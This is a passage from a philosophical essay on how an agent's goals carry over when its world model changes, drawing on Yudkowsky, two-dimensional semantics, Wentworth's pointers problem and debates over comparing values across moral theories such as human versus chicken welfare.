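David Papineau reaches a similar conclusion about scientific terms. In *Theory-Dependent Terms* (1996), he compares electricity with caloric, the fluid that was supposed to flow from hot bodies to cold ones. Scientists once took both to be fluids and later found that neither was. They kept the word "electricity" and dropped "caloric", although the two discoveries had much the same structure. Papineau suspects the reason is partly social, since researchers who want to appear to continue a tradition keep its vocabulary and rebels invent their own. He doubts that there was usually an objective reason to keep or drop a term.

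He doesn't find this alarming, because the scientists were only deciding how to use words and could state the same facts either way. The decision matters more for an agent with a goal. The mass-maximizing agent can describe both of its options in either vocabulary, but it still has to choose which set of bodies to make.

### Three ways to settle a feeling about warmth

Externalists would welcome the conclusion of Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Rescuing the utility function*, that people who value warmth should go on valuing it once they know what heat is. But Yudkowsky presents this as advice about what to value, not as a consequence of the physics. He likewise treats the gloomy reaction that "there is really no such thing as heat" as resting on a further claim about value. Physics shows that heat is not one of the basic constituents of the universe, but not that only basic heat is worth having.

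He describes three agents. The first has positive feelings about warmth and has just learned about vibrating particles. It knows that it is confused and wants to resolve the tension. The second has erased all its feelings about warmth. The third feels about disordered kinetic energy the way people feel about warmth.

Both unconfused agents are reflectively consistent, meaning that neither the one that erased its feelings about warmth nor the one that values kinetic energy wants to change its own values. So if the confused agent wants only to become consistent, it has no reason to prefer one outcome to the other. Yudkowsky calls this a "reflectively consistent degree of freedom".

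Yudkowsky argues for keeping the value by appealing to the confused agent's existing intuitions. He suggests that it does not seem sensible to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere. This appeal would not persuade an agent that had already erased its feelings, just as an argument for valuing paperclips would not persuade people. Yudkowsky accepts that his advice is in a sense circular, since it relies on an unrefined notion of what one "should" do, which may itself need rescuing. People have some protection against a bad resolution because they can't rewrite their own minds. Someone who decides that warmth is worthless will still have the old feelings and can, in Yudkowsky's words, "just snap out" of it.

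One could object that the confused agent did have an answer, the one that fit its intuitions. This is quite persuasive for warmth, since hardly anyone would choose to erase the feeling. But Yudkowsky's harder cases have more than two resolutions. Suppose a man believed in caloric and had a worked-out theory that caloric was what made heat good. When he learns that there is no caloric, he could give up on warmth, value whatever is most like caloric, perhaps electricity, or discard his theory, return to the original feeling and attach it to kinetic energy. Yudkowsky prefers the last option because the theory came from a factual mistake.

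In Yudkowsky's next example, which involves no such mistake, Alice believes in private property and then realizes that property consists of atoms and that her own body constantly exchanges atoms with the air. She could keep her theory and say that she owns a changing collection of atoms, or she could set it aside and work out afresh what her feelings about ownership and reward imply. Yudkowsky doesn't think it's obvious which she would or should prefer.

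More generally, he doesn't know which of a person's moral theories ought to survive a change of world model. He lists several rules, including keeping every theory that fits the new model without an enormous stretch and keeping only the feelings that came before any theory. He regards each rule as internally consistent, but the choice between them matters. He notes that Christian beliefs about souls helped bring about opposition to slavery, so someone who discarded every conviction with a factual error in its history might lose some of the best ones.

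### When redrawing a category is a value judgment

The program that wants diamond and discovers carbon-14 faces a similar choice on a smaller scale. Suppose one factory would make 100 kg of ordinary diamond, and another would make 60 kg of ordinary diamond and 60 kg of carbon-14 diamond. If carbon-14 counts as carbon, the second factory makes more diamond, 120 kg to 100 kg. If it doesn't, the first makes more, 100 kg to 60 kg. Either definition of carbon would have worked while the program knew only about whole atoms, but now whoever writes the new definition also determines which factory the program chooses.

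Few people care how this question is answered, but they do care about Yudkowsky's parallel case of the chimpanzee. Chimpanzees are not persons if a new definition of "person" requires recursive language, but they may well be if empathy and means-end planning are enough. In Arbital's article on ontology identification, Yudkowsky argues that the program or person who redraws such a category thereby "decides a value-laden question".

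The decision also extends to cases that nobody had in mind. A definition of "person" that required recursive language would exclude human infants as well as chimpanzees. Most people would see that as a reason to change the definition, which suggests that they were using their values to choose it, rather than first discovering what "person" meant and then consulting their values.

A philosopher who believes in moral facts could say that there is a correct answer about chimpanzees that people are trying to find. If so, the case is one of goal uncertainty, provided that people's goal was to care about whatever truly deserves it. But moral facts would not settle the question for someone whose goal was simply to care about persons, in the sense she had learned. She learned to apply the word to people who had all the abilities at once, so her sense of it does not specify how much each ability counts.

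Yudkowsky suggests that the routine part of the problem may be separable from the contested part. A program might first learn to attach its goal to at least ordinary carbon-12, then identify the borderline cases and ask somebody about them. This would be a sensible design, though somebody would still have to decide those cases.

### When the refinements agree

Externalists can concede much of this and still deny that it often matters. Papineau's main argument supports them. He divides people's assumptions about a thing into those that are clearly part of the definition of its name, those that clearly are not, and those in between. For example, it may be unclear whether having a nucleus is part of the definition of "atom", but the smallest parts of matter that chemists can separate do have nuclei, so "atom" refers to the same things either way. People need to choose between definitions only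 when a discovery shows that they refer to different things, which Papineau thinks is rare.

Likewise, if every refinement of a goal ranks one option above another, the agent can act without deciding which refinement is right. In the mass example, both readings rank three bodies at rest above two moving ones unless the pair travels faster than about 0.745 times the speed of light. Rivat (2025), in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, argues that a physical term's success should depend on whether its referent can be specified within the range where the theory is accurate. Where Newton's theory is accurate, maximizing mass leads to practically the same choices on either reading.

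Refinements can also agree for practical reasons. Carbon-14 decays into nitrogen with a half-life of about 5,700 years. If the program's utility is the total time that carbon atoms spend in diamond, then over a million years 60 kg of carbon-14 diamond adds only about as much utility as half a kilogram of ordinary diamond. So the program should build the first factory whether or not carbon-14 counts.

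This reply works well for an agent that faces the kinds of choices its goal was formed around, where the refinements are indistinguishable in practice. It is weaker for an agent that pursues its goal to extremes, where the refinements can call for completely different actions. A powerful agent told to maximize mass will look for the most massive arrangement it can find. Relativistic mass is proportional to energy, and the total energy of an isolated system never changes. So if the agent counts everything in such a system, including its own fuel, nothing it does will affect the total relativistic mass. If it instead adds up the rest masses of individual bodies, it can increase the total in many ways, such as by slowing things down and turning their energy into new particles.

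The reply can also fail when all the refinements put the outcomes in the same order. Suppose the agent can choose between two 1 kg bodies moving at 0.6 of the speed of light and a gamble with a 0.6 chance of three 1 kg bodies at rest and a 0.4 chance of one. The moving bodies have 2 kg of rest mass and 2.5 kg of relativistic mass, so both readings rank them above one body at rest and below three. The gamble's expected mass is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2 kg on both readings. The agent should therefore take the gamble if the goal refers to rest mass, and the moving bodies if it refers to relativistic mass. Since nearly every real choice involves some risk, agreement about which outcomes are better isn't enough.

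Some of the difficult cases already arise in ordinary life. People decide every year how to treat chimpanzees, for example. Wei Dai's copied and merged minds would be even harder, because an agent that could make them could produce as many borderline cases as it liked.

Yudkowsky's agents present a more basic difficulty. The agent that values kinetic energy and the agent that has erased its feelings disagree about every choice in which warmth is at stake, including whether to light a fire on a cold night. An externalist will say that erasing the value doesn't count as a refinement, because it was never an acceptable way to make the value precise. Most people would surely say the same about warmth. But which refinements are acceptable then depends on a judgment about which parts of the old goal were worth keeping, and the confused agent has not yet made that judgment.

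## The view that the goal already contains an answer for each model

People in an ontological crisis have not yet judged which parts of an old goal are worth keeping, but their present dispositions may already determine what they would decide if they learned the facts and thought them through. If so, their goal already has an answer for the new model, and they just haven't worked it out. They would be like somebody who has never multiplied 387 by 46. She may have no opinion about the product, but the rules she uses for multiplying already determine that it is 17,802.

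On this view, a goal is a single function that covers every world model the agent might come to accept. Its inputs are a model *m* and a state *s* described in the terms of that model, and its output is a utility *U*(*m*, *s*). An agent that doubts which model is true can find the expected utility of an act *a* under each model and then average the results:

EU(*a*) = Σₘ P(*m*) Σₛ P(*s* | *a*, *m*) *U*(*m*, *s*)

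If the agent doesn't know what *U* returns for some model, it is uncertain about the result of a calculation. The program's goal of getting more of the crystal in its tray was like this, since "whatever crystal is in the tray" covered both diamond and moissanite. Defenders of the view think ordinary goals work much the same way, although nobody has written the rules down. They agree with externalists that there is a fact about what the goal requires, but think the agent's own dispositions determine how that fact depends on the world.

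### Water in two dimensions

The most developed version of this idea comes from the philosophy of language, where it is called two-dimensional semantics. Its best-known defenders, David Chalmers and Frank Jackson, wanted to accept Putnam's and Kripke's examples without giving up the idea that speakers understand their own words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics*, they think people can grasp how a word's reference depends on their surroundings without knowing what the word refers to. Oscar didn't know in 1750 that water was H₂O. But if he had learned that the clear, drinkable liquid in the lakes around him was H₂O, he would have concluded that water was H₂O, and if he had learned that it was XYZ, he would have concluded that water was XYZ.

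Oscar can therefore consider a possible world in two ways. He can suppose that it is the world he lives in, or he can describe it as a way things might have been while keeping his beliefs about his own world fixed. Chalmers's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* sets out the combinations for "water" in a table like this one.

| World taken as actual | What counts as water in a description of Earth | What counts as water in a description of Twin Earth |
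|---|---|---|
| Earth, where the lakes contain H₂O | H₂O | H₂O |
| Twin Earth, where the lakes contain XYZ | XYZ | XYZ |

The top row shows Putnam's result that people on Earth who know their chemistry should say there is no water in the lakes of Twin Earth. The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, shows what "water" refers to in each world if that world is the actual one. Chalmers calls the function on the diagonal the word's primary intension and the function in the row for the real world its secondary intension.

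An agent that is unsure which world it lives in should use the diagonal. Suppose Oscar wants as much water as possible and thinks it 80% likely that his lakes contain H₂O rather than XYZ. He can buy ten barrels from the lake or twelve barrels of H₂O from a laboratory. The lake barrels are worth 10 to him whatever the lakes contain. The laboratory barrels are worth 12 if the lakes contain H₂O and nothing if they contain XYZ, so their expected utility is 0.8 × 12 = 9.6, and he should buy from the lake. If he used the top row for both possibilities, he would value the laboratory barrels at 12 and the lake barrels at only 8, which would make sense only if he knew that water was H₂O.

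Oscar's counterpart on Twin Earth has the same diagonal, so if he has the same evidence, he should make the same choice. The two men want different liquids in one sense, as Burge's argument implies, but they have the same goal in the sense that matters for choosing under uncertainty.

### Judging cases without a definition

Chalmers and Jackson (2001) argue in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation* that a person can be able to apply a concept without having a definition of it. This is their reply to the objection that people are unlikely to have anything so elaborate in their heads. Their example is based on a famous paper by Edmund Gettier. Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford, and he infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones doesn't own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is justified and true, but readers readily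 see that it isn't knowledge, even though four decades of attempts had produced no definition of knowledge that philosophers generally accept.

Chalmers and Jackson conclude that anyone who has a concept can, with enough information and reasoning, tell what it would apply to if a given scenario were actual. The information needn't contain the concept. For example, people can work out where the water is from a description of the appearance, behavior and distribution of H₂O molecules that never uses the word "water".

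This view would explain why people often manage to carry a goal over to new physics even though nobody has a formula for doing it. If the owner of Wei Dai's robot had a full description of the particles in her living room, including their large-scale arrangement and what people do with them, she could in principle pick out the coins. The robot could not, so the view may be true of the owner's goal but not the robot's.

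The ability can also depend on other people. In an example from Chalmers and Jackson, the astronomer Leverrier uses "Neptune" for whatever planet is disturbing the orbit of Uranus. His wife knows only that Neptune is something he is looking for. She could identify it too, but she would need information about his intentions as well as about the planets. Similarly, a robot that wanted whatever its owner would call a coin could have an answer for each model without being able to recognize coins by itself.

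In a footnote, however, Chalmers and Jackson allow that some of our concepts may not have a determinate application in possibilities that depart greatly from what we presuppose about the world. Ontological crises often involve such possibilities, so anyone who thinks that a goal has an answer for *every* model claims more than Chalmers and Jackson do.

### Lewis's recipe for theoretical terms

David Lewis's *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) helps show where the goal could lack an answer for a model. If a theory introduces a new term *t*, we can write the theory as one long sentence, T(*t*), and replace the term with a variable to get T(*x*). This describes a role in words that people already understood, and the term refers to whatever fills that role.

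Lewis illustrated this two years later with a detective who tells the guests at a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body, and describes what each of them did. The guests can follow the story without knowing who X is. If it turns out to be true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard and of nobody else, then those three are X, Y and Z.

The recipe has three possible outcomes. If exactly one thing fills the role, as H₂O does for "water", a goal that mentions the term carries over easily. In the second case, several things fill the role about equally well, as with Newton's "mass". Lewis thought in 1970 that the term would then refer to nothing, but by *Reduction of Mind* (1994) he preferred Field's view that it might refer ambiguously. In the third case, nothing fills the role, as with caloric. Lewis allowed that a near fit can still deserve the name, but electricity doesn't come close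 enough to being caloric.

The recipe therefore yields a utility only when a single thing fits the role well enough. If several things fit or none does, a defender of the view has to rely on some further disposition of the agent, such as what a jade collector would do on learning that jade is two minerals. Not all two-dimensionalists think the agent will always have such a disposition. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Jackson accepts that a word's meaning may be too indeterminate to settle some hard cases. People may then have good practical reasons to change the meaning, but he denies that the change would bring them closer to what they meant all along.

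### The happiness of ghosts

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth discusses a goal whose object may not exist. He claims that human values are a function of the latent variables in people's models of the world. People care about trees, cars and other people, which they infer from what they see and hear, and hardly at all about the light that reaches their eyes. They want other people to *be* happy, not just to look happy. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of several possible worlds and asks her to rank them. She may rank a world with a genocide highly because none of the pictures shows it. If the AI learns her values from her rankings, it may conclude that she objects to genocide only when it is reported in the news.

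Wentworth's model of a person also shows how a goal can have answers that nobody has computed. The person's utility depends on an enormous number of variables, including the happiness of strangers she will never think about. To choose well, she only needs to know how her utility changes with the few variables her choice affects, so she doesn't need to compute the total.

But all of these variables belong to her own model, and some may not correspond to anything in the world. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts if there are no ghosts. The general question, which he calls the pointers problem, is which things in the world or in another world model, if any, correspond to the variables in the agent's model.

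In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), Abram Demski points out that the example doesn't look like much of a problem at first, since if there are no ghosts, there are no unhappy ghosts to worry about. To make the ghosts more important, he supposes that a woman and almost everyone she knows try to make their ancestors' ghosts happy, and that they give this as the reason people should be honest, work hard and refrain from murdering their relatives. If she learns that there are no ghosts, much of her morality loses the only justification she has ever given for it.

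Demski explains why even this may not be a serious problem. The woman explains her values entirely in terms of ghosts, but her mind may still be able to evaluate a world without them. If her beliefs already include how she would respond to learning that there are no ghosts, an AI that understood her well enough could work out what she would then value. She may also overestimate how much her values depend on ghosts, since she would probably pull her child out of a river without thinking of her ancestors.

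Suppose she has a free day and can either hold a ceremony for the ancestors or mend her cousin's roof. The ceremony is worth 10 if there are ghosts and nothing if there are not. Mending the roof is worth 6 if there are ghosts, because they like families to help each other. She thinks ghosts are 50% likely, so the ceremony has an expected utility of 5. If she would value family loyalty just as much without ghosts, mending the roof is worth 6 either way and she should do it. If she would stop valuing family loyalty, mending the roof has an expected utility of only 3 and she should hold the ceremony. If she is unsure, she can treat her doubt about her own values as one more unknown in the calculation. With 80% confidence that she would go on valuing family loyalty, mending the roof has an expected utility of 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 6 = 5.4, so she should mend it.

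In Demski's next version of the example, the woman knows that if she lost her belief in ghosts she would eventually find other things to believe and do, but she doesn't trust that her reaction would be a good one. She might keep nearly all her values and drop only the explanations. She might drop everything she had explained in terms of ghosts, and be left with pleasure, beauty and dancing at parties. Or she might try to keep what she would have come to value anyway and discard whatever the belief in ghosts had distorted. Even if an AI told her with certainty which of these she would do, she would still worry, because she never doubted that she would react in some way. Demski concludes that she needs philosophical help, and he regards this as the essence of the problem.

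### Working out the missing values

A defender of the view could say that the woman's other values determine what she should do. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that people's values are connected closely enough for an observer to predict many of them from a few. On his view, people value an outcome according to how they would judge it if they encountered it, so they can have values about things they have never considered. For example, he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is highly confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom. He infers this from more basic values that nearly everyone has, such as health.

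His formula for the value of an outcome *o* is

V(*o*) = r(*o*) + Σ Impact(*o*, *x*ᵢ)

where r(*o*) is the value of *o* for its own sake and Impact(*o*, *x*ᵢ) is the difference that *o* makes to the expected value of some further outcome *x*ᵢ. His example is a woman called Miriam who wants a flu vaccination. Suppose that having the flu is worth −100 to her and not having it is worth 0, and that she thinks the vaccine lowers her risk from 20% to 5%. Her expected loss from flu is 5 with the vaccine and 20 without it, so the impact is 15. If she also dislikes injections enough to give this one a value of −2 in itself, being vaccinated is worth 13 to her. If she learned that she was already immune, it would be worth −2.

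This helps the view a good deal, because an agent's dispositions don't have to include a separate reaction to every possible outcome. A few basic values and a model of causes and effects can generate answers even for catastrophes that have never happened. It also lets us describe the woman's situation more precisely. The value she places on honesty is r(honesty) plus the impact of honesty on the ghosts' happiness. If she stops believing in ghosts, the impact disappears and r(honesty) remains. So whether she still values honesty depends on whether she also valued it for its own sake, which a good psychologist may be able to discover.

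There may be no clear fact, though, about whether a person values something for its own sake. John Stuart Mill observed in *Utilitarianism* that people who at first want money only for what it buys often come to want it for itself. Somebody who has connected honesty with ghosts since childhood may never have had occasion to separate the two. The formula also gives no guidance about the happiness of the ghosts, which she valued for its own sake and not for the sake of anything more basic. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open whether an AI should help a person get what she wants or what she would want if she knew better, as when she smokes only because she falsely believes that smoking is harmless.

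In his Arbital article on rescuing the utility function, Yudkowsky suggests another way to find the answer, which is to imagine what you would have grown up thinking if you had always known the truth and nobody had ever suggested you should panic about it. Somebody who had always known that heat is disordered kinetic energy would probably value a warm room as much as anyone else. Yudkowsky applies the same test to moral responsibility, which many people find hard to reconcile with physical laws that govern everything they do. He thinks a good way of reconciling the two would be one that a person who had grown up knowing about those laws would quietly take for granted.

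This test is better than asking how people would react on the day they hear the news, because it removes the shock. It works well for warmth, since the feeling doesn't depend on any theory of heat. It works less well when the mistaken belief helped shape who people are. If the woman had grown up without believing in ghosts, her parents would have had to teach her honesty in some other way or not at all, and her values as an adult would depend on what they chose. The test doesn't specify which of the many possible childhoods to imagine.

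Yudkowsky gives an example of a mistake that is even harder to remove. Aliens are born feeling that whatever their Hive Queen commands is right and that she knows everything, but they begin to suspect that she does not. They cannot go back to feelings from before the mistake, because it is part of the feelings they were born with. They could accept the commands of queens who know a lot, or try to build a queen who knows as much as possible. Yudkowsky thinks they would more likely ask the Hive Queen what to do.

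### Different ways of reflecting

If a goal's answer for a new model is whatever the agent would conclude after ideal reflection, somebody has to say what ideal reflection is. Demski lists four proposals from AI research, which all try to define what people would value if they could think better than they do:

- In iterated amplification, the answer is the one that a person would give if she could put questions to other people who had the same kind of help.
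- In debate, it is the winning side of an idealized argument between AI systems, with humans as the judges.
- In recursive reward modeling, people specify what they want with the help of powerful AI systems that they have already aligned by the same method.
- Coherent extrapolated volition, which is Yudkowsky's proposal, asks what people would think if they were somewhat smarter, knew more and had grown up longer together.

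These procedures could easily lead to different conclusions about the ghosts. A woman who consults people much like herself may keep the values she shares with them, while a skilled debater may talk her out of those values. If she and her neighbors had grown up longer together, they might have developed a morality that none of them would now recognize.

The result can also depend on the order in which people learn things. In an example from Mark Wilson's *Predicate Meets Property* (1982), islanders who have never heard of aircraft see a plane fly over and call it a bird. If they had first come across a plane on the ground in the jungle, they would have called it a house and seen no reason to classify planes as birds. The planes are the same in both cases, so the islanders had no single disposition about what to call a plane. Similarly, the woman might keep her family's traditions if she first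 learned how much good they do, and abandon them if she first learned that a priest had invented the ghosts to collect offerings.

The usual reply is that such reactions aren't ideally rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Objections to Generalized 2D Semantics* describes a similar exchange about words. Janice Dowell and Andrew Melnyk argue that what people say about an imagined scenario may differ from what they would say if they were in it. Chalmers and David Braddon-Mitchell answer that people whose responses differ in this way weren't ideally rational when they thought about the imagined scenario. Likewise, an ideally rational islander would consider both ways of discovering planes and notice that an accident had influenced her choice of word.

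This reply deals with carelessness and forgetfulness, but an islander who has noticed the accident still has to decide whether planes are birds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it an open question what ideal rational reflection involves. If "ideal" just means reaching the right answer, the reply assumes that there is a right answer, which is the point at issue.

### Reactions that the agent would not endorse

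Suppose every reasonable way of reflecting would lead the woman to lose interest in her children, take up drinking and never regret it. She is horrified to hear this and asks her friends to stop her if it happens. She seems entitled to ask this, since learning that she *would* stop caring about her children doesn't give her a reason to think that they wouldn't matter.

AIXI-atomic raises the same worry, because it ignores the diamonds on Earth even though it has an answer for every model it can consider.

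Defenders of the view can reply that only some reactions count. Peter Railton argued in *Facts and Values* (1986) that what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of her would want her *actual* self to want. The informed version acts as an adviser and doesn't have to recommend her own way of life. A woman who had stopped believing in the ghosts and started drinking heavily might still advise her former self to look after the children. But the adviser is also a product of the reflection that the woman distrusts, so she might reasonably not want to rely on the adviser alone.

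Chalmers and Jackson's theory gives the defenders only limited support. Their main thesis is that a complete description of the world's physics and conscious experience, plus a marker for one's own place in it, settles the everyday truths about it. But they argue for this only for natural phenomena such as water and life, and they set evaluative truths aside. People who know all about the molecules in a lake don't have to wonder whether it contains water, but the woman could know everything about a world without ghosts, including how she would come to feel about it, and still wonder whether she ought to feel that way.

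She could ask to see the result of her reflection in advance and reject it if it horrified her. Yudkowsky considers such a check in his Arbital article, where one person sees what each method of extrapolating people's values would lead to. One objection he gives is that the ancient Greeks might have been horrified to see how little people in the future would value a glorious death in battle, and most people today would say the Greeks would have been wrong to reject that future.

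The best reply is probably to let the woman's own standards decide which kinds of reflection count. She may trust long conversations with people she respects, distrust clever debaters, and reject any conclusion she could reach only by drinking. Demski proposes something similar for AI systems. He thinks they should pursue people's values using models that, by those people's own standards, track the things they care about well. Relying on the woman's own standards answers the worry about endorsement better than a bare prediction does, because she already accepts the standards that lead to the result. She can also revise them if she finds reasons to.

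Her standards may still permit several methods that lead to different results, and she would be content with any of those results afterwards, just as there are several reflectively consistent ways to resolve a confusion about warmth. The most plausible version of the view is then a modest one, on which her goal has an answer wherever all the methods she would accept give the same result. They may well all support continuing to help her family, in which case she should mend the roof. If they give different results on whether the ceremonies are worth keeping for the sake of tradition, her dispositions don't settle the question, and she will have to decide it.

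## When expected utility is enough and when values must be put on a common scale

Someone who knows what her goal requires under each world model still has to combine the verdicts, because she usually has to act before she knows which model is true. If a single utility function covers every model, she can average its results in the usual way. Where model *i* has probability pᵢ and gives act *a* an expected utility of *u*(*a*, *i*), the value of the act is

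V(*a*) = Σᵢ pᵢ *u*(*a*, *i*)

Now suppose she has a separate utility function *u*ᵢ for each model, which records only how she would rank gambles if she were certain of that model. If she is indifferent between getting B for sure and tossing a coin for A or C, then B is halfway between A and C in utility. But her rankings don't determine the unit or the zero point, just as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. She could replace *u*ᵢ with αᵢ*u*ᵢ + βᵢ, where αᵢ is any positive number and βᵢ is any number, and still rank every gamble under model *i* the same way.

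If she makes this replacement in every model, the difference in value between two acts is

V(*a*) − V(*b*) = Σᵢ pᵢ αᵢ [*u*ᵢ(*a*) − *u*ᵢ(*b*)]

The βᵢ cancel because they add the same amount to both acts, assuming that her choice does not affect which model is true. A single utility function has only one α, which multiplies the whole sum and so cannot change which act comes out ahead. Separate functions each have their own αᵢ, and these do not cancel. If one act is better under model *i*, a large enough αᵢ puts that act ahead overall, and her rankings do not determine how large the αᵢ are.

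The program whose goal was more of the crystal in its tray avoided this problem because its utility was measured in kilograms for either crystal. Suppose its designers had instead written one function for the case where the crystal is diamond, in kilograms, and another for the case where it is moissanite, in grams. Each function would rank the factories correctly if the program were certain which crystal was in the tray. The diamond factory would still have an expected utility of 80, but the moissanite factory's would rise to 0.2 × 300,000 = 60,000. The program would build the moissanite factory, even though it still assigned diamond the higher probability.

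### One human or ten chickens

The designers could easily correct that mistake, since the conversion between grams and kilograms is known. The right conversion is harder to find when the models disagree about minds. Suppose a man can spare either one human or ten chickens from a painful injury. He gives even odds to a brain-size account of the mind, on which a chicken's pain counts 1/100 as much as a human's, and an equality account, on which it counts the same.

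He might count the human's pain as 1 on both accounts. Sparing the human is then worth 1, and sparing the chickens is worth 0.5 × 10 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 10 × 1 = 5.05, so he should spare the chickens. But he could equally count one chicken's pain as 1 on both accounts. Sparing the chickens is then worth 10, and sparing the human is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1 = 50.5, so he should spare the human. Both calculations use the same probabilities and, within each account, the same ratio of human to chicken pain.

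The calculations differ in how they compare one account with the other. Let *k* be how much a human's pain counts on the equality account, relative to how much it counts on the brain-size account. If we set the human's pain at 1 on the brain-size account, the values are

Sparing the human: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × *k* = 0.5 + 0.5*k*

Sparing the chickens: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 10*k* = 0.05 + 5*k*

The two are equal when *k* = 0.1. He should spare the chickens if *k* is higher and the human if it is lower. Fixing the human unit amounts to assuming that *k* = 1, and fixing the chicken unit to assuming that *k* = 0.01.

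The contradiction resembles the two envelopes problem. One envelope contains twice as much money as the other, and you pick one at random. Call the amount in it *x*. The other envelope seems equally likely to contain *x*/2 or 2*x*, which averages 1.25*x*, so you should switch. But after you switch, the same reasoning implies that you should switch back.

The mistake is to treat *x* as a fixed amount. If the envelopes contain $10 and $20, you gain $10 by switching from the smaller amount and lose $10 by switching from the larger, so you gain nothing on average. Counting in dollars solves the puzzle because a dollar is worth the same in both cases. The man with the chickens needs a unit worth the same on both accounts, and it is unclear whether he has one.

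### Whether the doubt is factual

On his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik says he thinks the answer depends on whether the doubt is factual or moral. In one of his examples, somebody can create either one happy human or two happy elephants for a minute. She measures happiness by how many neurons fire per second in certain parts of the brain. Scientists have measured this in humans, so she knows that the human is worth 1. They haven't measured it in elephants, and she thinks the two elephants together are equally likely to be worth 0.5 or 2. The elephants are worth 1.25 on average, so she should create them. There is no paradox, because a neuron firing is worth the same whatever the measurements turn out to be.

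In the moral version, she knows all about elephant brains but is undecided between two utility functions. Both give the human 1, while one gives the pair of elephants 0.5 and the other gives them 2, so the elephants again average 1.25. But she could multiply the function that favors the human by 1,000 without changing any of its rankings, and the human would then average 500.5 and the elephants 251. Tomasik concludes that no multiplier is the right one. He thinks how much brain size matters is a moral question, so he would reject both calculations about the ten chickens.

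He also applies the argument to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which the universe keeps splitting into branches. Suppose it will split into 1,000 equal branches overnight, and you can produce either 2 units of good today or 1 unit in every branch tomorrow. If the branches divide the original universe's value among them, acting tomorrow is worth 1 unit, so you should act today. If every branch matters as much as the original did, acting tomorrow is worth 1,000 units, so you should wait.

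At even odds, if we hold the value of the original universe fixed, acting tomorrow is worth 500.5 and acting today is worth 2. If we instead hold the value of a branch fixed, acting tomorrow is worth 1,000 and acting today is worth 1,001 (the average of 2 and 2,000). So the paradox can arise even for someone who is certain that the many-worlds interpretation is true, if she doesn't know how her goal applies to it.

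Holden Karnofsky ran into the problem in 2018 while working out how the grantmaker Open Philanthropy should divide its money among causes. He considered a 50% chance that a chicken's interests count 1% as much as a human's and a 50% chance that they don't count at all. If a human's weight is held fixed, a chicken's expected weight is 0.5% of a human's, so a grant that helps 300,000 chickens is better than one that helps 1,000 humans. If a chicken's weight is held fixed instead, a human is worth 100 chickens on one view and an astronomical number on the other, so even a 10% chance that only humans matter would have practically the same effect as certainty.

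Karnofsky found it more intuitive to fix the human unit, since the view that includes animals seems to find more value at stake in the world. But he knew of no clear principle for choosing that unit. He wrote that the doubt "could be interpreted as" moral, and he did not think confidence that animals lack consciousness could justify a human-centered view. People might instead hold that view because they believe in special obligations to humans, or because they distrust explicit guesses about how much animals matter. Averaging the guesses would ignore this distrust, which is a doubt about method.

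Michael St. Jules argues that the uncertainty is largely factual and that people should keep the value of human experiences fixed across theories of consciousness. People know from their own experience how bad pain is, and learning more about the brain doesn't change this. For example, nobody decided that human suffering mattered less on learning that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons rather than 100 billion. Theories of consciousness try to explain what people already care about, and the open question is how much of it other animals have. St. Jules compares this to discovering that ice is water. Somebody who valued water would learn that the world had more of it than she thought, but she would still value each glass as much as before.

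This is close to the externalist idea that people use samples to fix what a word refers to. It sets *k* = 1, because a burn hurts just as much whichever account of the mind is true, so the man should spare the chickens. The argument also explains why it would be odd to fix the chicken unit, since nobody reading about the problem knows what it is like to be a chicken.

Two impartial groups can therefore agree on all the probabilities and still disagree about what to do. Suppose humans and aliens agree that an alien's pain is equally likely to be half as bad as a human's or twice as bad. Humans who hold the value of human pain fixed should value an alien's pain at 1.25 times a human's. Aliens who hold the value of alien pain fixed should value a human's pain at 1.25 times an alien's, so each group would give priority to the other. St. Jules accepts this because each group has direct knowledge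 of something the other can't observe.

People can also use more than one of their own experiences as the unit of comparison. Suppose somebody gives even odds to a frustrated ambition being half as bad or twice as bad as a toothache. The ambition is worse in expectation if she fixes the value of the toothache, and the toothache is worse if she fixes the value of the ambition. St. Jules agrees that this brings the problem back, and suggests doing a separate calculation for each starting point. His argument therefore works best when the two accounts disagree about how much of one familiar feeling a chicken has. If they agree about everything that happens in the chicken but disagree about whether it is enough like human pain to matter, more facts about chickens won't settle the disagreement, just as more facts about carbon-14 won't establish whether it counts as diamond.

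### Whether a common unit exists

James Hudson gave a more general reason for pessimism in *Subjectivization in Ethics* (1989). He imagined an agent who is unsure whether pleasure or self-realization is the only thing worth having for its own sake. To weigh the two theories against each other, she would have to know how many units of pleasure ("hedons") a unit of self-realization (a "real") is worth. But she is certain there is no such rate, because on either theory one of the two things is worth nothing. Hudson concluded that she cannot hedge against being wrong about ethics the way people hedge against being wrong about the facts.

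This argument is strong when the theories have nothing in common, but weaker when they share a value. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes two utilitarians who have the same conception of welfare and agree about every choice that affects only humans, but only one of them also cares about animals. It seems obvious that saving a human life matters equally on both views, and that one view just adds concern for animals. Someone torn between the two views isn't uncertain about the value of human welfare, so she can use it as a common unit.

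Tarsney (2018) defends a similar position in *Intertheoretic value comparison*. He argues that some classes of theories share principles strong enough to support precise numerical comparisons. Other theories may be too different to compare, but he denies that this is a general argument against weighing moral theories by their probabilities.

The reply from shared values is less helpful for the man with the ten chickens. His two accounts agree about every choice that affects only humans, since both imply that sparing two humans is twice as good as sparing one, but they also agree about every choice that affects only chickens. This agreement therefore supports the chicken unit as well as the human one. The same problem does not arise for MacAskill and colleagues' two utilitarians, because one of them gives chickens no value.

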